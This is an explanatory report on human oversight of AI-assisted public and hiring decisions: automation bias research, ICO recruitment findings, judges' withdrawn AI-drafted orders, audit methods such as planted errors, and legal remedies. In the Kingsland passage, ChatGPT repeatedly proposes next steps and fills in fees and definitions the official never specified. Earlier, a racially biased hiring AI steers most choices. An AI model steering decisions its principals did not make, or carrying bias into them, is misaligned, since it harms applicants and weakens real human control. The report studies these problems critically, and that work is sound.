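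Results have improved since then. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors working with the AI still didn't reliably beat the AI alone. Researchers call the tendency to discount a system's advice algorithm aversion, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats it as the opposite of automation bias. Both can lower the quality of decisions, so a low rate of agreement with a tool doesn't prove good judgement.

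The most reassuring result comes from real consultations in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot for patients about to see a specialist. The researchers suspected that specialists might adopt the chatbot's assessments wholesale, so they tested whether software could distinguish the notes of specialists who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The software did little better than guessing, and the notes showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

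This is good evidence that the specialists weren't copying. It is weaker evidence that they caught the chatbot's mistakes, because accepting one wrong suggestion in every fifty consultations would hardly change the notes overall. The specialists also had the patient in front of them and could ask again, whereas the hardship officer has only a file.

### Officials, volunteers and recruiters

Few experiments have used officials. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. Participants considered a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts. They received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information gave them reason to doubt it. In none of the experiments did they follow the algorithm more than the expert, which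 suggests that they were not especially inclined to defer to algorithms.

The researchers also looked for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it in the second experiment, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. They did not find it among the civil servants, who took part shortly after a scandal over the Dutch tax authority's discriminatory use of an algorithm in childcare benefits. The scandal may have made them more careful than usual.

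These results support comparing AI to a colleague's memo, since people treated the two sources alike. But they don't show that officials resist bad advice, because someone who followed human experts and algorithms equally, and both too readily, would show no automation bias in this design.

A hiring experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues had a much more worrying result. According to *BiasLab* (2026), people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI selected the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose equally across groups. In a choice between two groups, a move from 50% to 90% would mean the AI changed at least four in ten choices. By contrast, the Wisconsin judge discussed earlier moved only 5.6 percentage points towards a risk tool's recommendations.

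Participants' responsibilities may explain part of the difference. The hiring experiment did not include human resources professionals, as Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) point out in *Resume-ing Control*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that having to answer to others reduces the bias, while complex tasks and time pressure may increase it. A working official is more accountable than a volunteer in an experiment, but an official with 200 files and eleven minutes for each is also under time pressure.

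Between September and December 2025, Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI in hiring. The recruiters believed they had the final say, and often described the AI's work as low-level. Yet they used it to define what a job required, write the criteria for scoring interviews and summarise what candidates had said. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" because a recruiter can judge every candidate conscientiously but against criteria that a model wrote.

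Many of the recruiters felt they had little choice about using AI because their managers wanted it, applicants were using it, and they needed to keep up. They reported only small gains in efficiency, and the researchers saw signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing the skills they would need to notice a bad summary.

Interviews are a good way to learn what people believe about their work, but they can't establish whether different criteria would have led to a different hire. The sample is also small and unusual. The researchers messaged 560 people to get 19 of the 22 interviews, and three participants withheld details because of company policy.

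### Rejected at a glance

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* looked at how British employers organise this work, using evidence that more than 30 of them gave voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. It was not an audit or an investigation. Most of the employers regarded their tools as decision support because hiring managers looked at scores, usually on a dashboard, and chose by hand who went through to the next stage, but the ICO disagreed in many cases.

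Employers mostly used the tools before any recruiter had spoken to a candidate, and for jobs with many applicants or for graduates with short CVs. The tools scored written applications, answers to interview questions, and performance in games or personality tests. The recruiter had usually chosen which traits counted, such as being adaptable or resourceful, and how much weight each carried.

One company in the ICO's *Key findings* gets about 10,000 applications for 100 places on its apprentice and graduate schemes. One person spending a minute on each would need 167 hours, or about four and a half working weeks. Employers buy scoring software to avoid that work, so a promise that a person considers every application conflicts with their reason for buying it. The ICO saw this conflict most clearly in rejections.

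The manager in the red, amber and green case described earlier had been trained to review every score, but he still rejected the red candidates at a glance. ICO staff frequently saw evidence that managers at other companies were also unlikely to look at low scorers.

The tool's score determines which candidates the manager focuses on, so the same process can, in effect, give some candidates a human decision and others an automated one.

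The manager is also unlikely to discover that he should have looked. When the software overrates a candidate, she does badly at interview and he learns that a green score can be wrong, but he never meets the candidates it underrates. After a few recruitment rounds, he will have seen several green scores proved wrong and no red ones, so he will probably trust low scores more than the evidence warrants.

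Employers could fairly reply that recruiters skimmed large piles of CVs long before software scored them. Some good candidates went unread then too. But a recruiter skimming 10,000 CVs sees at least a little of each candidate.

Some employers say that no person is involved in rejecting applicants. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

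The employers who spoke to the ICO volunteered, and they may have been more confident in their practices than those who declined. If so, the findings would be too favourable, though companies with doubts may also have come forward for advice. The ICO studied procedures and did not follow what happened to candidates, so it can't say how many of the red candidates deserved an interview, or whether any particular person lost a job because of a score.

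### Three minutes in Kingsland

Employers' descriptions of their procedures leave out how individual people used the tool. In autumn 2026, the journalist Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to more than 120 American local governments, asking for chatbot transcripts connected with writing laws. Some refused, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent a few screenshots. Lee Spell, city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, since 2014, sent his entire ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions, from November 2023 to September 2026.

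In *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (Transformer, 2026), Hsieh reports his findings. Ordinances are general rules, not decisions about one person, but the records give an unusually full view of someone with the final say over AI drafts.

In December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT data centre rules that another Georgia county had proposed and asked for a version for Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute, and it wrote and edited most of the document that the city council passed 3–0 in March. Before the vote, one council member praised the work and admitted not knowing who had done it.

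The ordinance restricted large data centres to light and heavy industrial zones, but Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). Georgia law requires a public hearing before zoning decisions. The city had not held one, though Spell maintains that it may not have been necessary. The title of the Raw Story article quotes an instruction he gave ChatGPT while writing to an environmental group about the missing hearing. News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reports that he apologised in a public notice in May, when the city was considering a 90-day suspension. The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026).

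A set of rules on water backflow took even less time. *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l’IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026) reports that the whole session, in October 2025, lasted about three minutes. ChatGPT wrote a first draft and offered to turn it into a complete ordinance, and Spell agreed 40 seconds later. It then offered a resolution setting fees and a guide for staff and customers, and he agreed to both. The city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. The city's water superintendent told Hsieh that a $25 annual fee in the package should have been a one-time charge.

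From April 2025, ChatGPT ended more than half of its replies to Spell by proposing a concrete next step. He did not always accept, but each time he did, he let it make further choices about fees, deadlines and definitions that he had not specified and may never have considered separately.

He says that people review every ordinance and that AI does not run the city. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) reports that he also said the city will use ChatGPT's text as written if it meets the city's needs without editing. That is acceptable in principle, since a reviewer who finds no fault in a draft has no reason to change it.

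The three-minute sessions are weaker evidence against Spell than the AI Governance Institute suggests, because chat logs record only time spent with the chatbot and he could have read the drafts elsewhere. He had two weeks to do so before the backflow vote and more than two months before the data centre vote.

The surviving mistakes are stronger evidence. Comparing the data centre ordinance with the city's list of zones would have exposed one. A planning official from another county, shown Kingsland's rules on tiny houses, noticed that they set a minimum distance without specifying whether to measure it from the nearest house or from the property line. Someone who has thought about a rule before adopting it can usually explain what it means, but when Hsieh asked what certain terms in another resolution referred to, Spell told him that he would have to ask GPT.

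We can't tell from Kingsland how common this is. Spell was the only official who handed over everything, he used a free account with limited access to the strongest models, and the city had no AI policy. His early sessions were mostly routine, such as revising emails. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that logs from cities in Washington State look much more like these early sessions, with staff fixing code, formatting spreadsheets and softening letters. Those logs aren't a fair sample either, because the reporters concentrated on the two cities that had answered most quickly and fully.

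Courts tend to review their work more thoroughly than a small city hall does, but they too have issued AI-assisted errors. In July 2025, two US federal trial judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious mistakes. Neals's order contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and Wingate's named parties who had nothing to do with the case. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley that October, the judges said that an intern in one office and a law clerk in the other had used AI in drafting, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

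The errors got through because both judges' offices had skipped the review, not because either judge had considered a doubtful sentence and wrongly accepted it. An outsider could not have known this from the orders, which bore a judge's name. The mistakes were discovered because each case had lawyers with a reason to read every line. Nobody knows how many other orders contain unnoticed AI errors, so we can infer very little from the two withdrawals about how often review fails in the courts.

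### How many errors survive a check

The number of a tool's mistakes that reach the public depends on how often it is wrong and how often the person checking fails to notice:

surviving errors = cases × error rate × chance that checking misses an error.

Suppose an AI tool drafts letters for 1,000 hardship applications and 60 of the drafts (6%) give the wrong outcome. If the officer misses 30% of these errors, 18 applicants get a wrong letter. If she checked no better than the very experienced radiologists, who were wrong on 54.5% of the scans with a bad suggestion, about 33 applicants would get one.

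| 1,000 applications | Wrong drafts | Chance of missing each | Wrong letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful check | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| Hurried check | 60 | 80% | 48 |
| Better tool, careful check | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| Better tool, hurried check | 20 | 80% | 16 |

In the last row, the council has bought a tool that makes a third as many mistakes as the one in the first row, but the number of wrong letters has barely fallen from 18. This can happen if staff check less carefully as a tool improves, which would be natural, since an officer who has read 49 correct drafts in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the fiftieth. Applicants are slightly better off, but the council would be wrong to assume that it had cut its errors by two-thirds.

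An average can also hide whom the errors affect. Suppose software grades 1,000 job applicants, 600 red, 250 amber and 150 green, and is wrong about 4% of each group. It makes 24 mistakes among the red candidates, 10 among the amber and 6 among the green. A manager who misses 95% of the red mistakes, half of the amber ones and a tenth of the green ones leaves about 28 of the 40 in place. About 23 of those 28 involve people he should not have rejected at a glance. Even excellent checking of the green candidates would make almost no difference to the total.

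A second reviewer helps if she looks independently. Two people who each miss 30% of errors, for unrelated reasons, would together miss only 9%. In Kingsland, the ordinance went to the council after the city manager. But a council member who assumes that someone capable wrote it will probably read it less critically, and the second check then adds much less than an independent one would. Two officers who read only the same summary will both miss whatever it leaves out.

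The formula counts the mistakes a reviewer lets through but not the correct drafts she changes for the worse. Most of the bail judges made this second kind of mistake when they overrode a risk score.

Organisations can measure a tool's error rate by checking a sample of its output, as the Home Office did with its asylum summaries. It is much harder to measure how often staff miss an error. Experiments do measure this, but the researchers planted errors in 30% of the mammograms and half of one group's written cases, and people who keep encountering mistakes may become more alert than they would be at work. They may also take an invented case less seriously than a real one. The ICO's employers gave no figure for how often staff miss errors. Kingsland's logs contain the drafts but not the corrections Spell may have made outside the chat, so readers can see some mistakes that his review missed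 but none that it caught.

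## Procedures meant to make the human decision real

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of British organisations using AI said that someone checks its output, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures don't show how many errors the checks catch. A council can find that out only if it records each step of the human decision, including what the officer opened, what she thought before she saw the tool's answer, and why she agreed with it.

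The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests dozens of such steps to the EU's own institutions, including workload quotas and deliberately inserted errors. It contains no trial results, and there is little evidence for most of the steps, though their costs are easier to estimate.

### An opinion before the answer

The hardship officer could record her own view before seeing the tool's summary and draft. She would read the file, mark it as an award or a refusal, and note the fact that decided it. She could still change her mind after seeing the tool's output, but the record would show the change.

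Researchers call designs like this "cognitive forcing" because they make people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the best-known test in 2021, asking 199 people to choose ingredients to lower the carbohydrates in a meal. Some decided first and then saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with showing people a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and a council has to apply its procedure to other staff too.

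Newer trials have had mixed results. De Jong and colleagues (2025) reduced over-reliance by showing people only part of the AI's explanation. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested several ways of presenting a language model's advice that were meant to discourage blind trust. Their 400 participants answered reasoning and estimation questions alone, then again with the advice. They relied on the advice less, but they generally got no better at relying on it only when it was right. An officer who becomes more suspicious of every draft will override more good ones as well as more bad ones.

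The participants were volunteers doing puzzles. In the trial by Everett and colleagues described earlier, doctors did better with AI whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs, so the order may not matter much for accuracy.

Recording a first view may be more useful as a way to measure the tool's influence. Suppose the officer's first view matches the tool's draft in 170 of 200 files, and her final decision matches it in 194. The tool has apparently changed her mind in 24 files, and a colleague can reread those to see which answer was better. Without the first views, the council would see only 97% agreement and couldn't tell how much of it was due to the tool.

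The drawback is that she has to read every file, which is the work the summary was supposed to shorten. The EDPS suggests periodically testing staff without the system, which takes less work.

### Links, reasons and time

A link from each sentence of a summary to its source page takes none of the officer's time unless she uses it. Caseworkers in the Home Office's asylum pilot complained when their summaries had no such references. But links could also lead her to trust a summary more without checking it more carefully. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people accepted a model's output more readily when it came with an explanation, whether or not the output was correct.

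A link also cannot lead to a fact that the summary leaves out. To help reviewers find such facts, the tool could list the pages that no sentence in the summary draws on. In the file of the applicant with the broken boiler, "not used: page 9" would point to the bank's letter. The list would help much less in a file with thirty unused pages.

Procedures also commonly require reviewers to give reasons. If the form asks for reasons only for overrides, so that agreeing takes one click and overriding takes four minutes of typing, an officer with eleven minutes per file has a strong incentive to agree. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, which predates the 2025 Act, therefore calls for reviewers to be able to explain both accepting and rejecting an output. Sargeant and colleagues think this is probably the best protection against rubber-stamping, but add that researchers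 still need to find out which kinds of documentation improve decisions.

At one minute per file, writing reasons would take the officer three hours and twenty minutes a week. The reasons would be of little use if she pasted in a stock phrase or had the tool write them. A form that requires a specific fact and its page number is harder to fill in without opening the file, and an auditor can check the answer.

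Reading also takes time, so the EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and breaks after demanding decisions. Giving officers this time is the most expensive measure here. If a proper review takes fifteen minutes, a 37-hour week covers 148 files, and the council needs about a third more staff to review 200. A minimum time on screen costs less but is less effective, since an officer can leave a file open while she answers email. For the same reason, time logs can't prove that she read a file, though they can reveal reviews too short for reading, such as thirty refusals signed in ten minutes.

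The officer may also need information that the tool never had. The ICO suggests that a review may not be meaningful if the reviewer sees only the data the system used, and that the reviewer might speak to the person concerned. According to LOTI, the controls that persuaded an Austrian court that decisions were not solely automated included training advisers to make independent assessments, keeping records, and discussing results with the people affected. In the boiler case, a two-minute phone call asking whether the applicant can access her savings would reveal the omission, even if the officer never reached page nine.

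### Why the override rate misleads

The easiest thing to log is how often officers depart from the tool. Suppose they override 18 drafts in 1,000. If the tool is nearly always right, this is what careful checking looks like. If the tool is often wrong, it is what idle reviewing looks like. The rate mixes three quantities:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong drafts that officers override, and *f* is the share of correct drafts that they override. A single number isn't enough to calculate all three.

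The council can estimate *d* by planting errors. Someone puts an error in the summary or draft for closed or invented files and mixes these files into the week's work, while the software blocks their letters from going out. Airport screening software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

In a simplified example, two councils use different tools but have the same override rate. Each has added 40 planted errors to 1,000 real drafts, and all the overrides of real drafts were right.

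| | Council A | Council B |
|---|---|---|
| Real drafts overridden | 18 of 1,000 | 18 of 1,000 |
| Planted errors found | 36 of 40 (90%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Implied number of wrong drafts | 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 | 18 ÷ 0.2 = 90 |
| Wrong letters sent | 2 | 72 |

Council A has a good tool and attentive officers, while Council B has neither. No one could have learned this from Council B's override log. Forty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share of errors officers catch. Council B's true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 35%, but even 35% is far below Council A's result.

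The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. A wrong bank balance is easy to plant and fairly easy to find, but a letter left out of the summary is harder to find and probably a more common error. A council should plant both kinds and report the results separately, because an officer who finds nine in ten wrong balances may find only one in ten missing facts.

Two planted files a week would take the officer about 22 minutes. Staff may also feel that their employer is trying to trap them. The EDPS would plant errors only where this doesn't harm officers' performance or affect members of the public, and it wants failures to lead to a review of the whole process instead of blame.

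A second reader takes a random sample of signed decisions and decides them again from the original files, without the summary. In Council B, about seven in every hundred letters are wrong, so a sample of 200 should contain about fourteen wrong letters. In Council A it would probably contain none. Unlike planted errors, the sample shows the real mistakes that reach applicants, including overrides that made a correct draft worse. But at eleven minutes each, rereading 200 files takes a full working week. The EDPS gives the example of sampling 10% of decision logs, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, it recommends that more than one person review each case independently.

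The override log is still worth keeping. The ICO advises organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject outputs, and why. It warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed the cases, though it does not treat frequent agreement alone as proof of rubber-stamping. The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that frequent changes to decisions after people challenge them may point to a faulty system, and the EDPS says a system should not be used if it needs frequent human correction to work. Setting a target for overrides would make the log useless, since an officer who must override 5% of drafts could meet the target by picking any ten files out of 200.

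### Flagging uncertain answers or hiding them

All these measures spread the officer's attention over every file or a random few. Some systems could instead direct that attention to the files where the model's predictions are least certain. Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. Under selective friction, the officer sees every prediction, and uncertain ones are marked with a yellow flag. Under selective abstention, the system withholds uncertain predictions, and the officer decides those cases unaided.

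Both need a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no prediction, Sargeant and colleagues use entropy. If the model gives "yes" a probability *p*, then

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 1 when the model gives each of two answers a 50% probability, about 0.47 when it gives one of them 90%, and 0 when it is certain. An organisation picks a threshold and treats predictions with higher entropy as uncertain. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, these are the predictions with a probability between about 32% and 68%.

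Models tend to be less certain about groups that are scarce in their training data, which creates a fairness problem. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to such a group. If the model is uncertain about 30% of them and 10% of everyone else, it is uncertain about 60 people in the group and 80 outside it. The group makes up 20% of the applicants but 43% of the uncertain cases.

Under abstention, those 60 people go through a different process from most applicants, perhaps with a longer wait and a result that depends more on which officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, which covers a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend such a rule as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim, but that is difficult when a less harmful option, such as friction, exists.

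Friction keeps everyone in the same process, but when the model narrowly favours an applicant, the flag may prompt the officer to refuse him. If she does this more readily for some groups, the flag harms the people it was supposed to protect.

Sargeant and colleagues prefer friction on legal grounds but leave open whether it improves decisions. They cite Angelova and colleagues' study of overrides as evidence about lenders, but its subjects were bail judges, so it is less relevant than it looks. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing only if the report carried five written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that these warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to assess the tool and the score has already influenced them.

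An English council would have to look into this before it started using the flags. Public authorities have a duty to consider how their actions affect equality, and the Court of Appeal found in 2020 that South Wales Police had breached it by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court did not need proof that the software was biased. For a council, reasonable steps would probably include counting who gets flagged and what officers do next.

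Neither design would help the applicant with the broken boiler. A model given "savings of £1,400" but not the bank's letter may recommend refusal with high confidence.

### What Article 14 asks, and what Green would add

Oversight is also a legal duty for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, though not until December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint Article 14, which sets out the duty, as adopted in 2024. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

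- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- "remain aware" that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

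The duty about over-reliance requires only awareness, which a training slide could provide. In the writing experiments described earlier, warning people about biased suggestions made no real difference, so an officer who knows about automation bias may still miss the bank's letter.

A required signature doesn't satisfy Article 14 either. Baum and Laux read the article as requiring someone "on the loop" who is ready and able to step in, whereas the officer who signs each letter is "in the loop." The officer can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux regard this as a problem the design has to solve. In a grant office, the overseer might instead be a manager who reads the results of the planted-error tests and has the power to switch the tool off.

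Green (2021) goes further than the Act. He proposes that a government agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show with empirical evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. This reverses the usual order, in which an agency adopts a tool, names a human as the safeguard, and leaves critics to prove that the safeguard fails.

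The main objection is the staff time that testing takes. Suppose a council wants to know whether a new procedure cuts the share of errors that officers miss from 50% to 30%. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, it needs about 93 planted errors under each procedure. If one file in ten contains a planted error, officers must decide about 1,860 files. At eleven minutes each, that takes 341 hours, or more than nine weeks of one person's time. Langer and colleagues add that such studies need specialists, that their results may not apply in other settings, and that organisations may have to repeat them when the system or the staff changes.

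A checklist is much cheaper than an experiment, but Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation can satisfy every item without having effective oversight. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. They suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist is inconclusive.

Green's proposal, which he aims at high-stakes uses, seems right for asylum, where nine weeks of one caseworker's time is very little given the number of people affected, and where the Home Office has not tested whether summaries change decisions. It would be excessive for a tool that searches the council's own guidance. Hardship grants fall between the two. A wrongful refusal can leave someone in a cold house, but the council can reverse it within days if it learns of the mistake. Councils that use the same tool could run one good test together,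 as long as each checked that its own officers performed about as well as those tested.

### A set of measures for 200 grants

The hardship office could begin with a small trial. Three officers would each decide the same 100 closed files with the tool. Twenty of the files would contain a planted error, and in 10 of those the error would be a fact left out of the summary. The trial would be a one-time effort of about 55 hours. If the officers failed to notice most of the missing facts, the council should use the tool only to search the rules and have officers read the files themselves.

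If the result was good enough to go ahead, the weekly routine might look like this, assuming 150 awards and 50 refusals. The minutes are guesses that the trial would refine.

| Measure | Files a week | Extra staff time |
|---|---|---|
| The tool drafts a letter only after the officer has chosen an award or a refusal | 200 | None |
| The summary links to its sources and lists unused pages | 200 | None, once the supplier has built it |
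| The officer reads the whole file before refusing, and notes the page with the deciding fact | 50 | 250 minutes |
| She tells the applicant that fact and allows a quick reply before she refuses | 50 | 50 minutes |
| She gives a one-line reason for each award | 150 | 40 minutes |
| She decides some files with the tool switched off | 10 | 40 minutes |
| She decides files with planted errors | 2 | 22 minutes |
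| A colleague decides a sample again from the original files | 10 | 110 minutes |

Refusals get most of the attention because mistaken refusals do the most harm. The first measure costs nothing and removes the recommendation implied by a ready-made letter. After six months the council would have results from 52 planted errors and 260 second readings, enough to detect a serious problem but not a small one. The council should repeat the trial whenever the supplier changes the model.

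Together, these checks take about eight and a half hours a week, which would use up most of the ten hours the tool saved the officer on simple files in the earlier example. A council that has already filled those ten hours with more cases won't have time for them. If it has to cut something, it could start with the reasons for awards. It should keep the full reading and the message to the applicant, because they can stop a wrongful refusal before it goes out, whereas the samples and planted errors mainly help people who apply later.

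## Accountability, records and appeal when a person signs

Checks inside the office will miss some mistakes, so the people affected need a way to find out what went wrong and have it corrected. Suppose the hardship officer reads the summary and the draft carefully, doesn't open the file, and refuses the applicant with the broken boiler because of her £1,400. Her options then depend partly on whether the law treats the refusal as automated.

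If a council makes a significant decision about an applicant without meaningful human involvement, it owes her the safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR, such as human intervention and a chance to make representations. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that these safeguards don't extend to a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced it. The council can therefore owe her fewer safeguards when an officer has considered her case. EU law has the same gap, because the GDPR's rights to human intervention and to contest a decision come from Article 22, which covers only solely automated decisions.

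This is less perverse than it sounds, because the applicant has already had a person's attention, which is much of the purpose of human intervention. But here she needs another safeguard, the chance to make representations. She could expose the mistake with one sentence about the 60 days' notice, which even a careful officer can't supply from the summary alone.

| What the applicant can do | Solely automated refusal | Officer meaningfully involved |
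|---|---|---|
| Use the Article 22C safeguards | Yes | No, though the council may offer its own review |
| Ask for a copy of her personal data, including a stored summary | Yes | Yes |
| Have wrong data corrected and incomplete data completed | Yes | Yes |
| Complain to the council, the ombudsman or the data protection regulator | Yes | Yes |
| Ask a court whether the decision was lawful | Yes | Yes |

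The right to have incomplete data completed suits her problem, because a summary that mentions her savings without the notice period is incomplete. But she can use that right only if she knows a summary exists, and using it doesn't oblige the council to change its decision. LOTI adds that decisions outside Article 22 will often still carry duties of transparency and human review, under wider data protection law or other public sector rules.

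Two rights in the EU's AI Act still apply when a human makes the final decision. An organisation that uses a listed high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people must tell them so, and anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Both rights depend on the Act's high-risk rules, so they will have little effect for the listed uses before December 2027, and they won't help if the provider has classed its summarising tool as merely preparatory.

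### Summaries that applicants never see

Asylum applicants have more at stake than hardship applicants and are no better informed about the use of AI in their cases. Alsherif and Deen reported in June 2026 that the Home Office doesn't tell applicants it is using AI, and that applicants can't see or correct the summaries of their own interviews. Neither asylum tool appeared in the government's public register of algorithmic tools. The Home Office had published no data protection or equality assessment for either, and it refused to disclose the prompt used to produce the summaries.

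A refused asylum applicant can usually appeal to a tribunal, which can hear her evidence again. If the summary omitted page 41 of her transcript, she can tell the judge what she said there without knowing why the caseworker overlooked it. This is a much stronger remedy than any right over data. But the appeal comes months later, and an applicant with a poor lawyer or none may not realise which fact she has to repeat. Hardship applicants generally can't appeal to a tribunal.

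Showing applicants the AI summary would achieve more than telling them that "we use AI to help process applications", which would achieve little on its own. Applicants know what they said and can spot an omission without rereading 50 pages. The Home Office would have to translate the summary and allow time for a reply, which would use up some of the 23 minutes the summary saves. The Home Office could start with the applications it intends to refuse.

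### Are chatbot logs public records?

An applicant can ask for her own data, but journalists and researchers who want to know how officials use AI must rely on public records laws. American authorities have disagreed about whether those laws cover conversations with a chatbot.

In September 2025, Josh Wood requested all ChatGPT histories from the Louisville, Kentucky, mayor's office since the start of the year. The city refused, and the Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025) upheld the refusal. The decision treats staff prompts as notes. It treats ChatGPT's replies as preliminary drafts because city policy requires a human to review every output, so no output can be the city's final word.

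Louisville's promise of human review therefore also kept the records of that review from the public. The Attorney General did not rule out that a ChatGPT output could be a final record in other circumstances, so a city with no review policy might have to disclose more than one that has such a policy. The decision also quotes an older opinion under which officials may keep or destroy such notes as they like.

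*“Preliminary” by Policy*, an article on the Kentucky ruling, explains the argument for secrecy, which is that releasing the thoughts officials had while still deciding could stifle contrary opinions. This is a fair reason to protect the arguments an official tries out on a chatbot, but it applies poorly to a summary of someone's application, which is supposed to state facts and may be all that the official read.

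The broadcaster WITF requested ChatGPT logs from more than two dozen Pennsylvania agencies, and in February 2026 the state's Office of Open Records largely sided with the state government. WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026) quotes a media lawyer who says every chat is still presumed public until an agency proves an exemption. The state released one log from its pilot, in which an employee asked ChatGPT to summarise an article on housing reform. The state's later housing plan made similar proposals.

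The state government replied that the plan didn't have to disclose the summary because it "did not meaningfully influence decision-making". The summary may well have had no meaningful influence, since housing advocates commonly propose the same reforms. But this approach lets officials judge for themselves whether AI influenced them, and outsiders mostly can't see the logs they could use to check.

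Some public bodies have released records of their officials' AI use. Reporters in Washington State obtained thousands of pages, and many of the AI-written documents they found lacked the label that state guidelines require. The Texas transport department also released numerous conversations with AI, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). The federal housing department and the city of Colorado Springs refused similar requests, both citing the protection for internal deliberation. As of September 2026, no American court had published a ruling on whether such conversations must be released. North Carolina's statute seems to favour requesters because its definition of public records, quoted in the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public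 Records Act*, includes "electronic data-processing records" in any physical form.

*Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), confirms that freedom of information law covers both the text that staff generate with AI for work and the prompts they used, if the public authority holds them. Exemptions can still apply, and an authority can't disclose a chat that nobody kept.

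A log can show things that don't appear in the finished document. Nobody reading the Kingsland city manager's letter about the missing hearing could have guessed the instruction to ChatGPT that Raw Story quoted. For decisions about people, the council should at least store the summary exactly as the officer saw it, with the date and model version, because running the same file through the tool a year later could produce a different one.

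### A duty to find out how the tool performs

Public law gives the applicant another argument, which applies even when a person made the decision. It comes from a 1976 House of Lords case, reported in 1977, about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council had dropped a plan to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, particularly because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and he ordered it to carry out the plan.

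Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he lost because he had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq argues that this duty to inquire should cover AI. When a system materially influences a decision, officials should check whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case. How far they must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the output. In the hardship office, the officer would have to find out whether the applicant can access her money, and the council would have to find out how often its tool omits such facts.

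The barristers who examined the asylum tools made a similar point about the Home Office. Huq mainly adds an explanation of how the argument could succeed under a test that strongly favours public authorities. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014, about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that the authority itself decides what to inquire into. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible.

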